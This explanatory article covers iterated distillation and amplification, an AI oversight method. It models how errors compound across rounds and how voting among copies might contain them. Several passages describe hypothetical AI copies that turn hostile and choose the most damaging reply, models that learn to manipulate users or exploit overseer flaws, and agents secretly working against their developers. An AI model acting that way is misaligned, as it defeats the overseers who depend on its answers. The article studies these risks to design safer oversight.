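# Iterated distillation and amplification: when the errors of a model that imitates humans compound

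## The training loop and the ways it can go wrong

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), also known as iterated amplification, is a proposed method for training an AI system on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge. A person answers hard questions by splitting them into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. A new model then learns to produce the resulting answers directly. It replaces the old model, and the cycle repeats. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) presented the first implementation.

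Each new model learns from answers that the previous model helped to write, so it can also learn the previous model's mistakes. Researchers disagree about what happens to those mistakes over many rounds. The mistakes may multiply, voting among copies may limit them, or training may filter them out. A model with reliable confidence estimates might also answer "I don't know" at steps where it would otherwise make a mistake.

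### Why train a model this way

A machine learning system needs a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. For some tasks a short program can provide the signal, such as by scoring a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. For others a person provides it, by labelling a photograph or judging how well a car drives. Christiano and colleagues wanted a signal for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these jobs or understand enough of the problem to judge another's attempt.

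A developer could in principle train a system on data about how real transit networks perform over the long term, but each new data point would take about ten years to arrive. In practice, developers often use a proxy instead, a quantity that is easy to measure and usually rises and falls with what they care about. Christiano and colleagues give user satisfaction as an example. A system that maximises satisfaction ratings hard enough may learn to maintain false appearances or to manipulate users into rating it highly.

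IDA builds the training signal out of smaller judgements that people can make. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Amodei assume that a person can identify the smaller pieces that make up a piece of the task, and can do the smallest pieces unaided. To defend a network, for instance, a person could ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. These questions can be divided further, down to whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

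The method is still largely a proposal. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using this family of oversight methods in production. Some working systems resemble parts of the loop. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a model splits a long prompt into pieces and calls itself on them, and the researchers trained a small model on the recorded runs of a much larger one. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) uses the name IDA for a loop that amplifies a model with extra computation, but it describes no human inside the loop, so its method differs from the one discussed here.

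### The procedure

The 2018 procedure involves a human expert, H, and two learned models. The answering model, X, is the one developers eventually want to use. The human model, H′, predicts H's next step, which is either to ask a subquestion or, once H has the sub-answers, to give a final answer.

Amplification is the step in which H and copies of X work on a question together. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes this as Amp(M), where a human answers a question with access to a model M. Here M is X. Given a question Q, H asks a subquestion Q₁ and a copy of X returns the answer A₁ = X(Q₁). H reads A₁, asks Q₂, and continues up to a fixed number k of subquestions. H then writes the answer A. The resulting transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A) contains k + 1 decisions by H.

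Training consists of four processes that run side by side:

1. H answers sampled questions with copies of X as assistants, and the system stores the transcripts.
2. H′ learns from those transcripts to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ takes over H's part. Together with copies of X, it answers many more questions, and the system stores each question with its answer.
4. X learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to give those answers directly.

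The fourth process is distillation: it compresses the work of a slow system, which makes many calls, into one call to a fast model. The slow system whose answers X learns to match is the overseer. One amplification followed by one distillation makes a round. If Xₙ is the model after n rounds, the next round aims for

Xₙ₊₁(Q) ≈ Amp(Xₙ)(Q)

on every question Q in the training distribution, with H′ standing in for H inside Amp.

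Describing training as separate rounds is a simplification. In the 2018 implementation, the four processes ran continuously, and X's training target changed as X improved. To make the target more stable, Christiano and colleagues gave the overseer an average of X over about 1,000 training batches instead of its latest version.

At the start X answers at random, so it can't help H. H can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. X can then help H give better answers to slightly harder questions, and it learns to copy those too. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess, Go and shogi, improved in much the same way. A slow search improved on the network's first guess at a move, and the network learned to predict the search's result. But AlphaZero's games had a definite winner, while IDA has no outside measure of a good answer. Its only standard is how H splits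 questions and combines the replies, so if H does this badly, nothing else in the loop detects the error.

### A small question tree

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, explain the loop with long multiplication, a toy example that they did not run. The question tree for 384 × 19 begins like this, with the answers filled in:

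- 384 × 19 = 7,296
  - 300 × 19 = 5,700
    - 300 × 10 = 3,000
    - 300 × 9 = 2,700
  - 84 × 19 = 1,596
    - 80 × 19 = 1,520
    - 4 × 19 = 76

The tree has three levels. Suppose X can already answer the four questions at the bottom. In the next round, the overseer splits 84 × 19 into 80 × 19 and 4 × 19, gets both answers from copies of X, and adds them. X then learns to answer 84 × 19 in one call, and it learns 300 × 19 the same way. A round later, the overseer needs only those two answers to reach 7,296, and after distillation X can give 7,296 directly.

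Training never requires building the whole tree, which would hold 29,524 questions if it were ten levels deep with three subquestions under each question. The overseer handles one question and the subquestions immediately beneath it. In the 2018 experiments, this took between 3 and 10 calls each to H′ and X. Hubinger explains that with unlimited data, computation and model size, the process would converge on an enormous tree of humans consulting one another.

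The saving makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose a copy of X once gave 80 × 19 as 1,420, so X learned that 84 × 19 = 1,496. In the next round, the overseer correctly splits 384 × 19 into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, correctly adds 5,700 and 1,496, and gets 7,196. The faulty step no longer appears in the working, because X now gives 1,496 in one call.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes the same risk in models that call themselves. A mistake in a subtask may spread and corrupt the final answer, especially as the recursion deepens. The paper also notes that these models are partly protected because a finished subtask returns only its answer and discards its working, so a mistake in the working that doesn't reach the answer can't affect the rest of the computation.

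### Why the human model matters so much

H′ is used to save human time, which is scarce. Christiano and colleagues needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H per task, while ordinary supervised learning required tens of millions of examples. Their H was a hand-written program, but a person who spent one minute on each query would need ten 40-hour weeks to answer 24,000 queries and more than 80 working years to answer ten million. Splitting a question and combining the replies is also easier to learn than answering it outright, so H′ should need less data than X. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require far more human decisions than their toy problems did, however.

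X trains only on answers that H′ produced with copies of X, never on H's own answers. X therefore learns about the human's standards only through H′, which acts at every node of the question tree.

Suppose that in the multiplication example H adds correctly, but H′ has learned to drop the carry from the hundreds to the thousands. H′ gets 3,000 + 2,700 and 1,520 + 76 right because neither sum involves that carry. At the top level, it adds 5,700 + 1,596 and gets 6,296 instead of 7,296. Every copy of H′ will make this mistake on that sum every time it runs. Such an error is systematic, whereas a random error would appear in some copies and not in others.

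### Where errors enter

The simplest source of error is a mistake by the human. A planner who habitually underrates the disruption caused by building works will do so when comparing transit designs, and a perfect H′ will reproduce the habit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of its examples is deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether a future AI system is covertly pursuing a goal of its own. The paper points out that IDA and its relatives assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. But experts disagree on questions like this one, and splitting the question up may leave several judgements of the same kind.

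A bad decomposition can produce a wrong answer even when every sub-answer is right. In the network example, a person might ask about attacks on the servers and attacks on the routers but forget to ask how the two interact. Both answers could be accurate while the network remained open to an intruder who enters through a router and moves on to a server. Bowkis and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which ten research papers each give evidence that a new system is safe and whoever combines them treats them as independent. If all ten rest on the same unproven assumption, the combined verdict is far too confident, although the evidence in each paper is reported accurately.

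Nobody knows how often good decompositions exist. Christiano and colleagues require only that the subquestions help the overseer do somewhat better than X alone, even if they don't divide the work efficiently. Their experiments could not test whether people can meet even this requirement on real problems, because a program did the splitting. Eight years later, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists as an open question which tasks can usefully be decomposed.

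H′ can also mispredict the human. The dropped carry is one example, and the moving target creates another. Early in training, the sub-answers from X are mostly noise, and H is right to ignore them. An H′ trained only on decisions from that period would keep ignoring sub-answers after they became good. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting new decisions from H and updating H′ throughout training. The new decisions help with the kinds of question H sees, but much less with a rare kind that never appears in the sample.

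Errors also arise when X fails to learn what its overseer does. The false answer of 1,420 for 80 × 19 is one such error if the overseer answered correctly. Evans and colleagues consider perfect distillation unlikely in general. A small network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single call even from correct examples, and no method can always compress an exponentially large tree of calls into one. They expect the errors to be larger on inputs unlike those in training. In the 2018 experiments, X was always less accurate than its overseer.

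The last source is a rare harmful failure. Suppose X reads log files correctly almost every time, but once in 10,000 calls it marks a line recording a break-in as harmless because of a goal or habit that training failed to remove. This failure rate, ε = 0.0001, would barely affect an average accuracy score, yet one such answer could matter more than thousands of arithmetic errors. Better knowledge or closer copying would fix the mistakes from the other sources, but here the model could already have given the right answer. Hubinger therefore pairs imitation with a separate check, in which the amplified system inspects the model in training for deceptive or otherwise catastrophic behaviour whenever the model inside the overseer changes.

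### Being wrong and being unsure

All of these errors do more damage when nothing marks the answer as doubtful. Christiano and colleagues let H mark doubt by returning an extra symbol, "?", when the sub-answers are inconsistent or inconclusive. In one of their tasks, finding the distance between two points x and y in a network, H asks for the first point on the path from x to y, receives an answer z, and checks whether z is next to x. If it isn't, H returns "?". Otherwise H asks for the distance from z to y and adds one.

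The check turns some errors into admissions of ignorance, but it misses others. If a point z is next to x but lies on an unnecessarily long route, it passes the check, and H then reports a wrong distance without indicating any uncertainty.

A graded measure of confidence carries more information than a single symbol, provided the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 200 answers with 90 per cent confidence in each, it is calibrated at that level if about 180 are right, overconfident if only 140 (70 per cent) are right, and underconfident if 196 are right. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) uses the same standard and reports that when language models are asked how confident they are, their answers do not match their error rates.

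Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time but always states 99 per cent confidence is overconfident. One that is right 60 per cent of the time and always states 60 per cent is calibrated, though it makes eight times as many mistakes. The second model's stated confidence is of little practical use because it is the same for every answer, so it cannot be used to decide which answers to check. To be useful inside a question tree, confidence has to be calibrated and also higher for answers that are more likely to be right.

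If the model's confidence is well calibrated, the system can defer on a doubtful step, either by handing it to the real human or by answering "I don't know". Evans and colleagues propose that a calibrated X answer directly when its confidence is high, with the system falling back on slower amplification when it is low. Hubinger notes that the model can fill the human's role more often when it is confident. These methods would fail with an overconfident model, because the steps that most needed checking would go unchecked.

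### Imitation and reward

The overseer can teach X in two ways. In training by imitation, the overseer writes its own answer and X learns to predict it. In training by reward, X proposes an answer, the overseer scores it, and X learns to give whatever scores highest. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in 2018 but suspected that many important applications would use reward. Hubinger treats the two as separate proposals and calls them imitative and approval-based amplification.

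Whether a model learns by imitation or from reward affects which errors survive. Suppose the overseer wrongly favours the cheaper transit design in 3 per cent of cases. An imitator will learn to do the same in roughly those cases. A model that learns from reward may discover which feature of those proposals misled the overseer and put it into every proposal it writes. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar effect in AI research agents. When training rewards human approval, the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

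The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues that training by reward pushes an agent towards calibration, because an agent that is consistently over- or underconfident earns less reward. Imitation, of which behaviour cloning is the plainest form, lacks this pressure and can leave a model overconfident where its human demonstrators knew more than it does. The essay also warns that a reward is hard to specify well and that a model may learn to exploit the flaws in it. Developers commonly train by imitation first and by reward afterwards. A model trained in that order could be overconfident, exploit flaws in its reward, or do both or neither, depending on how far the reward stage moves it from the imitator it started as.

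## The case that errors grow with every level of decomposition

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2018 paper, pointed out in 2016 that an amplified system can do more than any one copy of the model but is much less reliable, because its answer depends on many separate decisions and any of them can go wrong. If a copy makes a bad decision 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one bad decision in ten is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. With a hundred decisions it is 63 per cent.

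Distillation then turns this less reliable system into the next X, and the next overseer relies on ten of that model's decisions. Christiano warned that after several rounds the failure rate could approach 1 even if it started exponentially small. Suppose the failure rate starts at one in a billion and each round makes every decision depend on ten earlier ones. After nine rounds, a single answer depends on a billion of the original decisions, and the chance of at least one failure among them is 63 per cent.

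If each call in the ten-level tree of 29,524 questions fails with probability ε = 0.0001, the chance of at least one failure is about 95 per cent. To keep that chance to 1 per cent, the probability of failure per call would have to be below about 1 in 2.9 million.

These figures are based on the assumption that one failure anywhere ruins the final answer. That is too pessimistic for most ordinary mistakes, but Christiano was concerned with copies that work against the user. In his model, each copy does so with probability ε and is otherwise harmless. A hostile copy would choose the most damaging reply, so a single one might be enough to ruin the answer. Christiano proposed voting among several copies as a remedy, and thought that cascading failures could be fatal to the method if no remedy of this kind worked.

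### A condition for growth

Whether ordinary mistakes compound depends on how often a wrong sub-answer makes the answer above it wrong. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any experiment.

Let e(d) be the chance that the system wrongly answers a question whose tree has d levels. Three quantities determine it:

- δ is the chance of a new error at each level, whether from a bad split, a bad combination or imperfect distillation by X.
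- N is the number of subquestions under each question.
- s is the chance that one wrong sub-answer spoils the answer to the parent question.

On average, N·e(d − 1) of the sub-answers are wrong, and each of those spoils the parent with probability s. While these chances are small, they can simply be added:

e(d) ≈ δ + N·s·e(d − 1), starting from e(1) = δ

Each level multiplies the inherited error by N·s and adds δ. If N·s is greater than 1, the error grows exponentially with depth. If N·s is 1, the error rises by δ per level. If N·s is less than 1, the error approaches δ/(1 − N·s) as the tree gets deeper. With δ = 1 per cent and N = 3, the error rates are as follows.

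| Levels | s = 0.2 (N·s = 0.6) | s = 1/3 (N·s = 1) | s = 0.5 (N·s = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| Very many | 2.5% | keeps rising | keeps rising |

The approximation breaks down once the chances are large. With s = 0.5 it passes 100 per cent at the tenth level, which is impossible. If the errors strike independently, the exact formula is

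e(d) = 1 − (1 − δ)(1 − s·e(d − 1))ᴺ

and it gives about 52 per cent at ten levels, levelling off near 77 per cent. By then the system is wrong more often than not, although each level introduces a new error only 1 per cent of the time.

Better training at each level does not remove the threshold. Reducing δ from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent divides every figure in the table by ten, but when N·s = 1.5, about six more levels cancel the improvement. When N·s = 0.6, the same reduction permanently lowers the limit from 2.5 to 0.25 per cent.

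A similar threshold applies when a program learns to predict how an environment changes and feeds each prediction into the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the resulting error that grows roughly like ηLᴴ/(L − 1), where η is the largest error in one step, H is the number of steps, and L is the most by which a step can stretch the difference between two inputs. If L is greater than 1, small errors can grow exponentially with H. Errors grow more easily in a question tree than in such a chain, because each answer depends on several sub-answers. If each wrong sub-answer has a 50% chance of making the answer above it wrong, three subquestions per question are enough for errors to grow.

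### Which tasks pass errors upward

In the long multiplication example, any wrong partial product makes the total wrong unless another error cancels it. With two subquestions per question, N·s is therefore about 2, and a 1 per cent error rate at each step grows to 3 per cent at two levels and 7 per cent at three.

Rough estimates can behave the same way. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. A person could ask for the population, the number of pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage, then combine the three answers. If the consumption figure is ten times too high, the estimate will be too. Small errors may offset one another, but a large error in any of the three numbers usually carries through to the estimate.

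Some sub-answers are easy to check, which makes s much smaller. Leike and colleagues mention the problem of finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Such a route can take an enormous amount of computation to find, but it is quick to check. An overseer that receives a faulty route can follow it, notice the repeated or missing point and reject it. X could therefore propose bad routes most of the time without producing a wrong final answer. But if X wrongly replies that no such route exists, the overseer has no route to check, and the mistake may pass upward.

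Redundancy also helps. If a copy of X overlooks one line of a log file that shows traces of a break-in, the mistake does little harm when nineteen other lines show traces too, but it changes the answer to the whole question when that line holds the only trace.

The value of s can also vary within a single tree. Leike and colleagues imagine training an agent to write a fantasy novel, where assistants help the person judging the novel by summarising the plot, checking the spelling and assessing the prose. A missed spelling mistake would hardly affect the verdict, but a summary that left out a contradiction in the ending could reverse it.

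Safety assessments of AI systems are likely to be near the dangerous end of this range. Bowkis and colleagues consider a programme in which AI agents do research to estimate the probability that the next agent is not secretly working against its developers. They argue that this estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the research. If the next agent is approved, it may then do the next stage of the research, so a mistaken approval can affect every later assessment.

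Smaller questions make the tree deeper, so they don't fully solve the problem. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that any computable problem can be split into calls that each need exponentially less working context than a single unbroken line of reasoning. But the number of nested calls may have to grow exponentially with the size of that context. The proof assumes the model carries out every step correctly. If each step has even a small chance of error, a tree that deep would be usable only if N·s were below 1 or errors could be corrected along the way.

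In 2018, Christiano and colleagues found that iterated amplification solved their algorithmic tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the true answers, and with about twice as much computation per question. Errors did not grow out of control in these experiments, which shows that such growth is not inevitable, at least on short, precise tasks. But a program played the human, so the experiments provide little evidence about δ and s when people split the questions.

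### Imperfect copies of a person

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2018 that small differences between a model and the person it imitates might combine, over many copies and rounds, into a system that no longer behaves like the person at all. This failure would be less visible than the errors discussed so far, which are wrong or harmful answers at identifiable points in the tree.

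Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, and considered this the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach. He was worried about how quickly that assurance disappears as the imitation gets worse. He thought a copy exactly like Christiano but slightly less intelligent would still be fairly safe, while one that merely passed for human in conversation would offer no such assurance, because it could differ from a human in any way that people can't detect.

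A test for a desired property does not rule out additional, unwanted ones. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run it and confirm that it solves them, but it might also manipulate the computer's memory so that it sends out mobile phone signals. Likewise, a model trained to reproduce human answers could give the expected answers in every test and still contain something that its human demonstrators did not.

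Iteration makes compounding errors harder to rule out. The first model imitates a person imperfectly, and the next imperfectly imitates an organisation made up of copies of the first. For the method to work, the person's good intentions have to survive both the imitation and the combining of copies in every round.

Yudkowsky also estimated how much testing it would take to find a rare defect. Suppose the organisation exchanges a quadrillion messages, and changing a billion of them is enough to corrupt the result. A bad imitator then needs to alter only one message in a million, so it would still predict what the human writes almost perfectly. Comparing its predictions with a real person's output a million times would lower the odds in favour of the bad imitator by a factor of only about 2.7. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against it would take about seven million comparisons, each requiring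 a person to think for a day.

That calculation was for a scheme in which developers train a million models and discard those that predict people badly. Christiano replied that, under plausible assumptions, far fewer comparisons per bad model would probably be enough. By then he had also become pessimistic about the scheme for other reasons and preferred methods for inspecting and verifying a single model.

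Another part of Yudkowsky's argument applies even if every copy is faithful. If the people in a large organisation each work for one day and see only a small part of the problem, together they might carry out a calculation that none of them understands, much as clerks following simple rules could run a computer program by hand. The clerks' good intentions would not make the program safe, because none of them could tell what it was for. In the model above, δ could be zero at every question and the final answer could still be harmful.

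Lastly, Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation was harder than outperforming the person imitated. It is easier to build a Go program that beats a great historical player than one whose moves a scholar could not distinguish from that player's. A model that could imitate people very closely might therefore be powerful enough to be dangerous before the method had provided any safety. Using a weaker model would avoid this danger but give up much of the exactness that the safety argument relied on.

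Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but denied that the method depended on it. He argued that hostile behaviour comes from particular optimisation pressures, such as training that rewards a model for manipulating its judges, and not merely from imperfect parts. The aim is to start with weak models free of such pressures, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. The imitations would "mess up all over the place", which might make the system incompetent but should not turn it against its users.

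This would also need two other tools. The first is informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer judges a weaker model with some view of how that model reached its answer. The second is a set of techniques for finding the inputs on which a model would behave worst, or for showing that no such inputs exist. Christiano conceded that the approach would probably fail if either proved impossible. On the organisation of one-day workers, he saw a disagreement about how far people can break thinking into parts, and wanted to settle it by experiment on simple tasks.

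The reply weakens the demand for near-perfect imitation. It requires harmful behaviour to be extremely rare but allows ordinary mistakes to be common, as long as they do not grow out of control. But the overseer that looks for harmful behaviour is itself an amplified system, so if ordinary mistakes make it less competent, it will miss more of that behaviour. Christiano's argument therefore still needs some limit on how ordinary mistakes grow.

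### Whether the errors stay bounded

Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, say IDA rests on the "crucial assumption" that errors do not keep accumulating from one iteration to the next, citing Leike and colleagues. Leike and colleagues are more cautious, calling error accumulation "an important open question". The two assumptions they list are that a system can learn what users want accurately enough and that judging results is often easier than producing them.

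Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, a form of iterated amplification that trains by reward. A first agent learns from human feedback, then helps the human judge a second agent, which helps with a third, and so on. Leike and colleagues ask whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next, or whether developers can make the process correct itself, perhaps by using several agents together or training agents to look for errors. As the chain gets longer, the human does a smaller share of the work and so has fewer chances to notice a problem directly.

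They suggest that if error accumulation can be bounded and each stage of training produces an aligned agent, an argument by induction could cover the whole chain. The first agent is good enough, and if any agent is good enough, so is the one it helps to train. In the simple model, the second step requires some error rate e that does not increase from one stage to the next, which means that δ + N·s·e must be no greater than e. With δ = 1 per cent and N·s = 0.6, an error rate of 2.5 per cent meets this condition, since 1 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.5. With N·s = 1.5, no error rate meets it, and the induction fails however accurate the first agent is.

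Hubinger considers the tree that recursive reward modelling would approach if every model learned its reward exactly, and says that whether this tree would be aligned is "a very open question". Removing every training error would not resolve that uncertainty, because it concerns the human judgements and how they combine.

### One large step instead of many

If errors compound because the process is repeated, a developer might amplify only once. Under this proposal, the developer would train good models of individual people, let a very large group of these models work on a problem for a long time, and train one fast model to reproduce the group's answers. With only one distillation, distillation errors could not build up over successive rounds.

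Some existing methods use decomposition without the continual iteration of IDA. Ji and colleagues, who regard such methods as elementary instances of IDA, describe work in which AI systems help people summarise books by breaking the task into a tree of smaller summaries. These methods show that some of the benefit of amplification is possible without many rounds, but not that a single round would be enough for problems far beyond human ability.

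Distilling only once would remove only some of the errors. Suppose that the 1 per cent of new error at each level consists of 0.5 per cent from the human model and 0.5 per cent from distillation, with N = 3 and s = 0.5 as before. The ordinary loop gets a five-level question wrong about 13.2 per cent of the time. If the group works through all five levels before the only distillation, the figure falls to about 7.1 per cent. But N·s is still 1.5, because the human models in the group rely on one another's answers. At seven levels the group's error rate is 16.6 per cent, higher than the loop's rate at five.

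The group could avoid deep trees by giving each human model much longer to work alone, but each model's mistakes would then accumulate over a sequence of actions. Limiting depth also reduces ability. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that a model with one level of calls can match the best methods that keep all their reasoning in one sequence, while deeper recursion can solve problems that those methods cannot. The result assumes a fixed limit on working context. A group of people writing to one another might escape that limit if each could read enough of what the others had written.

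Computation is a more immediate obstacle. Without earlier rounds to handle the lower levels, a ten-level tree requires 29,524 answers from human models to produce one training example. Ten million examples would require about 295 billion answers without reuse. The ordinary loop would need 100 million answers for the same number of examples, assuming ten calls to the human model per question.

Supporters of the single step suggest training another model to estimate the group's conclusion without simulating every member, much as physicists treat a distant cluster of stars as one mass. But this model needs training examples, and simulating the full group takes too much computation to produce many. If developers train the model on small groups and then use it to replace parts of larger ones, they reintroduce repeated amplification and distillation. If they instead rely on it to generalise from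 small groups to large ones, it must handle inputs unlike its training examples, where distillation errors are likely to be greatest.

A single step is therefore most promising for problems that a modest group can solve directly. One version of the proposal uses models of the 100 or 1,000 best researchers in a field, on the grounds that a small number of people produce much of its progress. Simulating that many people might take a feasible amount of compute, and the result might be useful without further rounds. For problems that need a much larger tree, a single step either takes too much compute or requires the repeated rounds it was meant to avoid.

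## The case that voting among copies can keep errors down

Engineers have long dealt with occasional computing errors by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. This triples the computation but cuts an error rate of ε to about 3ε². In 2016 Christiano proposed a version of this for IDA, called reliability amplification. It is meant to restore the reliability that each round of ordinary amplification loses, and Christiano thought a loop that trains by imitation would need something like it.

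### Three copies and a vote

In Christiano's model, each copy has probability ε of being hostile. Otherwise it is good, meaning that it tries to help on every question it could receive. The aim is to combine several copies into a system that is about as capable as one copy but fails with probability much lower than ε.

The system draws three copies. They discuss the question, and then each proposes an answer. Each copy can approve any number of the three proposals, and the system picks the one with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

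If all three copies are good, so is the answer. If two or three are hostile, they win the vote, but the probability of this is only 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 3 in 10,000 when ε is 1 per cent. The difficult case is a single hostile copy, which occurs with probability about 3ε. If the system chose a proposal at random, it would pick the bad one a third of the time, which brings the probability of a bad answer back to about ε, no better than using one copy.

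The good copies therefore have to recognise each other's proposals, or at least do so better than chance. If the two good copies, A and B, approve each other's proposals and reject the one from the hostile copy, C, the good proposals get two approvals each and C's gets one. If C persuades B to approve its proposal too, all three tie with two approvals and C wins a third of the time. If C also persuades A, it wins outright.

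Let r be the chance that the bad proposal wins when exactly one copy is hostile. For small ε, the group's failure rate is roughly 3εr + 3ε². With r = 0, the rate falls to order ε², which Christiano regarded as about the best voting could do. With r = 0.1, it falls only to about 0.3ε. If r stayed at 0.1, a second layer of voting, among three groups of three copies, would lower the rate to about 0.09ε.

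### Voting and combining in turn

In the loop, the vote comes before the combination. Three copies of X answer each subquestion, the vote settles on one answer, and the human or H′ combines the settled answers. If a final answer depends on ten of them, any bad one ruins it and r is 0, one round changes the failure rate from ε to

1 − (1 − 3ε² + 2ε³)¹⁰

The table applies this formula repeatedly, assuming that distillation copies the overseer perfectly.

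| Failure rate at the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.027% | 0.0002% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 7.0% | 13% | 39% |

Voting removes more failures than combining answers adds if the model's starting failure rate is below about 3.5 per cent. The advantage then grows each round, whereas above that threshold the system gets worse despite the voting. With five copies per subquestion, the threshold rises to about 11 per cent, and a model that starts at 5 per cent drops to about 1.2 per cent after one round. The threshold falls as each answer requires more decisions. For three voters and N decisions it is roughly 1/(3N), so an answer that depended on a hundred decisions would need a starting rate below about 0.33 per cent.

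These figures also depend heavily on r, the chance that a hostile copy gets its way. Ten decisions multiply the failure rate by about ten, so a single vote among three copies has to cut it more than tenfold, which requires r to be below 1 in 30. If r is 1 in 10, the failure rate roughly triples each round with three voters, while nine copies voting in two layers would just about hold it steady.

The extra computation does not multiply from round to round, because distillation compresses the voting system into a single fast model. But distillation also has to preserve the gain in reliability. Christiano noted that the reliability of the human and of the training procedure limits what voting can achieve. If each distillation added 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate, the rate in the example would settle at about 0.6 per cent instead of falling towards zero. If it added more than about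 0.85 points, the rate would grow from any starting point.

Voting can also hold down ordinary mistakes in a question tree, even where N·s is greater than 1 and they would otherwise grow with depth. With a majority of three on every sub-answer, the chance x that one copy is wrong follows

x(d) ≈ δ + 3·N·s·x(d − 1)²

For δ = 1 per cent and N·s = 1.5, x settles at about 1.05 per cent, and the voted answers are wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time. Without voting, the same tree was wrong about half the time at ten levels. Voting reduces only errors that the copies make independently. It does not remove an error that all copies share, which still grows by a factor of N·s per level.

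### Trading ability for reliability

Voting among hostile and friendly copies has a drawback that ordinary redundant computing does not. If each copy has a day to work, it spends part of that day explaining its own proposal and criticising the other two, which leaves less time to find a good answer. Christiano was unsure whether the system could make up for this loss.

He put the trade-off as a condition:

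Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

Here Δ′ is the capability gained in one step of ordinary amplification, and R′ is the factor by which that step reduces reliability. Δ is the capability lost in one step of voting, and R is the factor by which that step increases reliability. The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability lost per unit of reliability regained. Logarithms appear because changes in reliability multiply from step to step, while changes in capability add.

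Christiano's inequality is the condition under which some mixture of amplification and voting improves both capability and reliability. With a steps of amplification and b steps of voting, capability rises if aΔ′ is greater than bΔ, and reliability rises if b·log R is greater than a·log R′. Both rise only if b/a is greater than log R′/log R and less than Δ′/Δ. Such a ratio exists exactly when log R′/log R is less than Δ′/Δ, which is equivalent to Christiano's inequality.

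For example, suppose each amplification adds 3 units of capability and makes failures ten times as common, while each vote reduces capability by 1 unit. If a vote halves the failure rate, it takes about 3.3 votes to reverse the increase in failures, so the system loses more capability than it gained. If a vote cuts the failure rate to a quarter, about 1.7 votes are enough, and the system keeps roughly 1.3 of the 3 units.

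When voting reduces ε to order ε², R grows as the model improves. A majority of three gives R ≈ 1/(3ε), or about 33 when ε is 1 per cent and 333 when it is 0.1 per cent. Enough amplification to recover the capability lost in one vote raises the failure rate by a fixed factor, and for small enough ε the vote reduces failures by more than that factor. Christiano therefore thought the scheme almost certain to work if voting reduced errors this much and the starting rate was low. If each vote only divides failures by a constant, the scheme's success depends on whether that constant is large enough. He considered this condition plausible but far from certain.

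### Several decisions in a row

Most useful work takes more than one decision, so a vote on each may seem the natural extension.

Three good copies might be planning the defence of a computer network. One wants to isolate the routers and work inwards, another wants to rebuild the servers, and the third wants to watch the intruder before doing anything. They vote to isolate the routers. After that, only the first copy knows what the next step was supposed to be. If it turns out to be hostile, or simply fails, the other two cannot carry on with its plan, and having three copies no longer provides protection.

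Christiano answers that the copies must agree on a plan as well as an action. The group has to turn any notes one copy would have made for itself into a version that any of them can use. A weaker arrangement would also work, in which any two copies can form such a plan and the third can judge between them if one later fails. Either way, the plan has to be explicit enough for another copy to follow, which may be hard when a good plan depends on a hunch that its author cannot put into words.

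### When a vote cannot help

Ordinary redundant computing relies on all the working machines giving the same right answer, but many questions have no single right answer. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If copies cannot recognise good answers that differ from their own, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and adding copies cannot bring the failure rate below 1 per cent.

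Approval voting avoids this if copies can judge answers they would not have given themselves. The jury theorem shows that the majority of a large group is almost always right when voters choose independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) notes that Everaere and colleagues extended the theorem to approval voting in 2010, assuming that voters are more likely to approve the correct option than any incorrect one. This assumption is easier to satisfy than agreement on a single answer, but the copies must still be able to recognise a good answer.

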